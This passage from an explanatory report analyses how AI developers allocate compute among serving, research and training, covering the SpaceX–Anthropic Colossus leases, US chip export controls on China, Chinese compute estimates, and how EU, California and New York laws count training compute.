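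Over one day, DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers to serve its models and 278 at the busiest time, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's figures. Moving servers to research in quiet hours therefore freed an average of 51 of them, or 410 chips, which is 18% of what DeepSeek needed at the peak. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the freed time was worth about $7 million a year. Freeing 18% of the example's fleet would provide 44,000 chip-hours a day, enough for one of the $190,000 trials about every two days.

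Developers can also charge less when demand is low. Chen (2025), in *AI by night*, reported that DeepSeek had cut its API prices by up to 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Chinese time. The discount began on February 26, 2025, and DeepSeek's server figures come from the following two days. Demand still fell enough at night for DeepSeek to move servers to research, so the discount didn't eliminate the drop, at least not immediately.

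Whether a developer should offer such a discount depends on what else the chips could do. In the running example, a fully used chip earns $8.19 an hour at list price and $2.05 after a 75% cut. The researchers should get the chip if an hour of experiments is worth $4.20, but if it is worth only $1.80, offering the discount is slightly better, before partner fees.

### Which jobs can wait

Chat users notice a delay of seconds, so developers need spare capacity for chats at busy times. Agents are easier to delay because many run without anyone watching, and the developer can pause one between steps. But if the developer uses the paused session's memory for other work, it has to rebuild the session's KV cache before the agent can continue.

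Generating synthetic data is the easiest job to interrupt, because the developer can stop at any time and lose at most the document in progress. The developer can also pause rollouts, but they become outdated if training continues in the meantime, and training soon runs out of rollouts to learn from.

Developers can pause a training run by saving its state, including the weights, and loading it later. If the software saves every 30 minutes, an unexpected stop wastes an average of 15 minutes of work, plus the time to restart. A planned pause wastes less because the software can save just before it. But developers usually can't remove a few chips from a run in progress, because all the chips hold parts of the same calculation.

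The main drawback of pausing is delay. If the example's final run could use the fleet for only 12 hours a night, it would take 80 days instead of 40, and the developer would release the model about six weeks later. That delay may be acceptable for an experiment but damaging for a final run when a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic's pattern fits this reasoning if it pauses its less urgent runs, but Albergotti doesn't identify which runs it pauses.

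### Renting chips to a competitor

The rule of equal value applies between companies too. If a chip-hour is worth more to another developer, a company can rent out its chips to that developer and both can gain. SpaceXAI's leases to Anthropic are the largest known case.

SpaceX had good reason to think Colossus 1 was worth more to others than to itself. It was moving its training to a newer site, Colossus II, and its prospectus described renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains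 that the mix of chip types made the site inefficient for training.

Mixing different chips does much less harm in serving than in training. When chips train one model together, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, but in serving, each group of chips can process its own customers' requests at its own speed. Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly for serving. Its capacity equals 46% of Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, so SpaceX gave up a lot of capacity to a direct competitor.

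Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies filed:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | after three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days, either side | 90 days, either side |

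The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, which works out at $5.27 per chip-hour. Many of these are newer than the H100, but the price is still high. The Decoder put the market price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in two months. Anthropic may have paid extra because few other sellers could deliver so many chips within weeks.

SpaceX also wanted to be able to take the chips back. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The right to cancel would protect Anthropic if demand fell, but SpaceX could also use it in a shortage, when Anthropic would need the chips most. Losing the chips would disrupt serving less than it would disrupt a long training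 run, provided the developer finds other chips within the 90 days.

The lease restricts SpaceX too. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily redeploy the chips to other customers or its own models because compute was so scarce. That was plausible at the time, but if Anthropic cancels because demand for AI has fallen, other customers will probably want fewer chips as well.

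### What long contracts do to flexibility

Developers need to order most of their chips long before they know how many customers they will have. In the running example, suppose a long contract costs $2 per chip-hour and short-term compute costs $3. If the developer commits to one more chip, it pays $2 whether or not it needs the chip, while if it waits, it pays $3 only when it needs one. Committing is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the chip is above two-thirds.

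That threshold falls to 50% if an unneeded chip can do research worth $1 an hour. If no chips are for sale at short notice, waiting could cost the developer $5.90 an hour in lost revenue, and the threshold falls to 34% even if a spare chip would sit idle. A developer that can move chips between jobs and expects shortages should therefore order more than it is likely to need for serving.

Once a developer has signed a contract to rent chips, it can change how it uses them but not how many it pays for. If demand is lower than expected, researchers will get more compute, since even an experiment worth $1 an hour is better than an idle chip. That helps research only while the company can afford the rent. According to Axios, Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that a company that did so could go bankrupt.

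According to Muppidi and Huang, Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045, mostly under contracts it can't leave. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals in the original prospectus would cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so it can pay for its commitments only if revenue keeps growing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* warns that the company could struggle if demand is close to saturation.

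The SpaceXAI leases make up about $37 billion of the $103 billion, so Anthropic could cancel more than a third of that annual cost on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In return for the leases' high price, Anthropic gets some protection if demand falls, though it would still owe the rest of the bill.

### Compute for safety research

AI safety research needs chips from the same pool. If a company ranks jobs by expected revenue, this research tends to rank low because many of its benefits go to people outside the company. Managers could instead give it a fixed share of the chips. That would protect the research when customers are waiting, but too large a share would waste chips that other teams could use better.

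OpenAI tried this in July 2023. It promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work and reported that the team never got it. According to Quartz's account of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

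A later New Yorker report, relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips can be good enough for small experiments, but the largest models may not fit in their memory, which makes those models difficult to study. Both reports rely on insiders, and OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute them.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, safety research's share of the fleet would have shrunk, because the promise covered only compute already secured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If the promise had covered a fifth of those, safety research would have had about 21,000, or 1.2% of the fleet two years later. "Secured" may also have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger.

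OpenAI does not appear to have promised safety research a fixed share since, but its safety monitoring now uses more compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced new monitoring. The monitoring takes about 20% extra compute, none of which is for research. If that overhead applied to all the work in the running example, it would cost $29 million a year, and the 10,000 chips would do as much as 8,333 did before. Safety researchers would then compete with customers and other teams for less usable compute.

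## Judging what hardware is worth under export controls and compute rules

The developers in the previous sections had good models, paying customers and experienced researchers, and they could get more chips if they paid enough. An actor that lacks a good model or customers may get far less from the same chips. An actor with good models, customers and researchers but restricted access to chips may get more from each additional chip than an American developer would.

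### What chips add for a particular actor

A government or lender can make a rough estimate in four steps:

1. Find the best model the actor can run, whether it trained, downloaded or stole it.
2. Estimate how much of the model's output its customers and staff would use.
3. Judge whether its researchers could turn experiments into better models.
4. Find the cheapest substitute, such as rented chips or another firm's API, and who could cut it off.

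A chip-hour is worth no more to an actor than the value of the work it makes possible or the cost of a substitute, whichever is lower. In the running example, an extra hour of serving brings in up to $5.90 when customers are waiting. But while the developer can rent a chip for $2 an hour, owning one is worth only about that much. If a law ends rentals, the value of the chips the developer already holds can rise toward $5.90 an hour.

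Someone who copies the example model's weights avoids the $19 million training run and all the experiments behind it. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $280,000 a year, can run 256 short chats or 30 long agent sessions at once. Adapting the model to a new purpose with 1 billion tokens of text would cost about $1,000 in chip time at 35% utilisation, though training needs more memory than running the model does.

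If the weights are free to download, the copier may not need its own chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* notes that outside hosting services offer DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Owning hardware then mainly adds privacy and the freedom to change the model. Chips are worth more to a thief, who has no legitimate host for the stolen model. In either case, the copier has only today's model and needs research skill or another theft to get the next one.

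A university group usually has skill but few users. It can download a good model and study it in ways an API doesn't fully allow. It uses chips in bursts. Ten five-day experiments on 64 H100s cost about $154,000 in rent, while renting the same chips all year costs $1.1 million. More hardware therefore adds little unless several groups share it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, set up a consortium to plan a shared public cluster called CalCompute.

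China is the main example of a country with capable laboratories but too few chips. It has the models, users and researchers, so a chip's value there depends mostly on the last step, which US law has been changing.

### How US rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score for both.

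```
total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits
performance density                = TPP ÷ processor area in square millimetres

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824     15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4
H20:  148 × 16 =  2,368      2,368 ÷ 814 =  2.9
```

According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. A second category begins at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, was just below these limits.

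The first version of the rule, in 2022, also used the speed of the links between chips as a criterion. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. In 2023, BIS replaced the link test with one for performance density, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many smaller chips, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains.

Neither TPP nor density counts memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 GB against 80) and higher bandwidth (4 TB per second against 3.35). In the running example, 10,000 H20s would take 268 days to train the model that 10,000 H100s train in 40, at the same utilisation. They would also take almost seven times as long to process prompts. But with 256 users and 8,000 tokens of context, 16 H20s would generate tokens about a fifth faster than 16 H100s, at rated speeds. That lead may vanish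 with much longer contexts, because attention then needs more arithmetic than the H20 can do quickly. The H20 would also suit the generation phase of reinforcement learning.

US export rules have since begun to cover memory. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These limited what Chinese chipmakers could build. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. A January 2026 rule then opened a route to export somewhat faster chips, with ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6.5 TB per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both ceilings, at 15,824 and 4.8 TB per second, and the newer B200 is above both.

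### The H20 and H200 decisions

The White House reversed the ban on the H20 in July 2025, after about three months, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Geopolitechs noted that Nvidia had reported no H20 sales in China for the quarter.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of those to US customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government took a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. The exporter also had to certify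 that the sales wouldn't take factory capacity from American buyers of similar or better chips (Federal Register, 2026). The policy covered only exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chips from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Chinese approval proved harder to get. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports that Beijing had agreed to the imports. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that Nvidia hadn't delivered any and that the buyers had pulled back because of guidance from the Chinese government.

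Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25, and several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

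The US may tighten its export controls again. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, relayed a comment by White House adviser Kevin Hassett at the end of November. He said Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

### The case for control and the case for selling

Advocates of export controls want to protect the US lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development safely requires keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips could also support some of the world's largest data centres.

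That scenario involves four times as many chips as Washington approved, which was up to 75,000 for each of ten buyers, or 750,000 in total. Even 750,000 H200s have as much arithmetic speed as nine sites like Huawei's in Horinger, described below, and far more memory than the same number of H100s.

Advocates of selling say that controls help China's chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for sales, arguing that shutting American companies out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the hope behind the policy was that access to an older Nvidia chip would slow China's push for independence while the newest ones stayed out of reach.

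Some evidence supports this view. Chinese firms developed their own chips faster after the first bans in 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips first ran popular models and are now starting to train them. So China can replace an inference chip such as the H20 sooner than a top training chip.

H200 sales could hardly have reduced Huawei's output in 2026, because that output was limited by a shortage of memory rather than a lack of demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. By then, the low performance of each Huawei chip will become the bigger problem. Sales might still matter later if software written for Nvidia's chips keeps developers from switching to Huawei's. But China's import limits weaken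 that argument, because blocking the H200 protects Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington decides.

The case for control is also incomplete, because its advocates rarely say how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without one, it is impossible to weigh the value of denying China a chip against the lost sales, except by assuming that a larger lead is always better.

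### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's total compute vary widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached nearly the same number from the compute that Chinese models require. ChinaTalk is confident only that the estimate is within a factor of ten, so the agreement may be partly luck.

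A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total.

The institute also gives the United States a 16-fold advantage. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, describes this as an advantage in AI computing power generally, but ServerNews more plausibly calls it an advantage in training compute. The figure can't be a ratio of total stocks, because sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, and even tripling that in 2026 would bring the total to 60 million.

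Satellite images give firmer evidence about single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI used the cooling towers to judge when each building opened, because moving fans leave coloured traces in the images. It estimated power use from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from Huawei's sales and the time chips take to install. The estimates came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power and a cost of $6.4 billion.

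Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The comparison leaves out memory, so the gap in capacity for serving models could be different. Horinger is growing, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to a projected 141,000 in early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too.

Eighty-one thousand H100-equivalents are still enough for a large training run. At 35% utilisation, they could train the example's model in five days and finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 41 days. Chinese chips would probably take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The greater difficulty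 is that the same chips also have to serve customers and run experiments.

China has enough electricity for its AI data centers. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that another campus in Inner Mongolia opened its first 120 megawatts in less than a year, at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. But Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's newest chips to do the same work, so a Chinese site using them needs that much more power to match an American one.

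### What shortages have done to Chinese firms

Chip scarcity affected serving first. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained and the company admitted that the model was very slow. Mint cited a report that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes how Moonshot nearly reached the limit of its servers after releasing Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions. Mint suggests that scarcity is one reason Chinese firms give their models away, because others can then serve the users that the developers can't. But the developer then loses most of the revenue from those users, which it could have spent on more chips.

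Evidence on research is newer and relies more on unnamed sources. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing rented chips would mainly hurt large pre-training runs, while American efforts to stop distillation would hurt post-training sooner.

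Chinese models have nevertheless stayed about six or seven months behind American ones, partly because trailing closely lets them benefit from American work, for example by copying methods and training on American models' outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without these benefits. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap for openly available models could grow to nine months, from between three and six. That growth would result from several changes at once, so the estimate doesn't show the effect of losing chips alone.

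### Renting chips in other countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. After October 2023, a company headquartered in China couldn't legally buy the best American chips anywhere, but it could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips.

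ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models. The share is higher for training because the rented chips are in larger clusters than the domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips equal roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. Some of China's leading models also contain numerical patterns typical of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese firms can get only by renting or smuggling.

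BIS closed part of this route in 2026. In May it issued guidance that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). On November 16 it released a rule on renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A data centre operator also needs permission to begin such a service with chips it already has. Operators already providing one have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

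Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 758 H100s. A cluster of that size would take almost a year and a half to complete the example's final run. But it could complete one of the $190,000 trials in just over five days, or run 47 copies of a downloaded model, which together would handle about 1,400 long agent sessions. The limit therefore restricts training large models far more than running experiments or using a finished model.

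The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources or workloads. Experiments and serving don't need links between sites, so a Chinese company might try to rent just under the limit at each of ten unrelated data centres. Whether that would work depends on how BIS interprets shared workloads. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule leaves out data centres in the United States, but expects BIS to clarify this.

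Lawyers disagree about how new the restriction is. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its rules because nothing was shipped to the user, and it supported a bill to change the law. BIS now says that many of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. An operator could therefore face questions about past contracts as well as future ones.

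The rule also affects the value of chips outside China. A data centre in Malaysia can keep its H100s or B200s, but it may lose its best customers. The region already has unused capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing limits can affect a project's revenue and the value of its collateral. Moving the chips may also be difficult, because shipments to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the user has an American parent company.

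The rule will probably hurt Nvidia less than the operators. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will mainly change who gets AI chips, without reducing the world's stock of them.

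All of this depends on enforcement. BIS will decide on licences case by case and has published no criteria for doing so. ChinaTalk expected the rule to slow China considerably if the Commerce Department enforced it, but doubted the department would after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Huang, who had resigned in November. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

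### Which uses count toward a training threshold

The rule on renting counts capacity, regardless of what the chips are used for, while laws on AI models usually count the operations used in training. For example, the January 2025 export framework controlled unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it with the November rule.

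The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The two laws count different work:

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts if done before deployment | Counts, including changes to an earlier model |
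| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Experiments on other models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Serving | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Under the explanatory recitals of the EU's AI Act, training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits that description, so its rollouts should count even though generating them is inference. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate the total either from its chips, their running time and their utilisation, or from the 6ND rule (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens).

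Generating synthetic data can push a model over the EU threshold. If the example's developer trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the run would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Generating data with the 100-billion-parameter model, as in the earlier example, would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10^25. Under SB 53, a developer at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could apparently have another model write any amount of training text without reaching the limit.

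New York's RAISE Act also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 added a minimum cost of $100 million, counting only the final training run. At the example's rent and utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million in 16-bit arithmetic, but only $80 million if 8-bit training ran twice as fast. The cost test would therefore have exempted some developers because they trained efficiently. The same version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law's definitions close to California's.

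### What a training threshold misses

A threshold on training compute applies equally to a company that runs one copy of a model and one that runs 625. It also doesn't cover anyone who uses a model without training it. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example's model, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over six times the compute used in the reinforcement learning run described earlier.

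As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold also covers fewer of the models that deserve attention, and it reflects little of what a model gains from distillation or from thinking longer.

Counting the inference a model performs in use is one remedy, but it would measure popularity more than ability. If the developer served the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP model, trained without synthetic data, on 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, the model would cross the EU threshold after 33 days, although its weights hadn't changed. If the weights were free to download, no one could add up the inference run by all the companies using them. Safety monitoring would also count, so a developer that checked its agents more carefully would reach the limit sooner.

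As a partial alternative in the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold by other criteria, including how many businesses and people use it. Users are easier to count than the FLOP they use, but a user count doesn't include the agents a company runs for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, but only for models that have crossed the training threshold.

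Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating companies by their total spending on AI development. That total would include experiments, data generation and unreleased models, most of which training thresholds leave out, so a company could not avoid regulation by moving work from its final training run to another stage. But R&D accounts depend on each company's definitions, as Anthropic's treatment of internal use shows, and a small company with stolen or downloaded weights would spend too little to be covered.

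A limit on total chip capacity would cover anyone running a copied model at large scale, and satellites, power bills and sales records make large capacity hard to hide. The limit would also cover many companies that have nothing to do with advanced AI models. BIS had to exempt commercial recommender systems from its rule on renting, and even that exemption requires a filing. A domestic law would need more exemptions, and a developer could try to exploit each one by describing its workload differently.

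A company's computing capacity is therefore a better basis for requiring reports than for imposing expensive safety duties. A company with more than a set number of H100-equivalents could report once a year how it divides them among serving, training and its own agents. Reporting would cost little compared with the chips. Regulators could keep using the training threshold to decide which models need testing, provided they lower or replace it as training becomes more efficient. They would at least learn from the reports how much computing the threshold leaves out.
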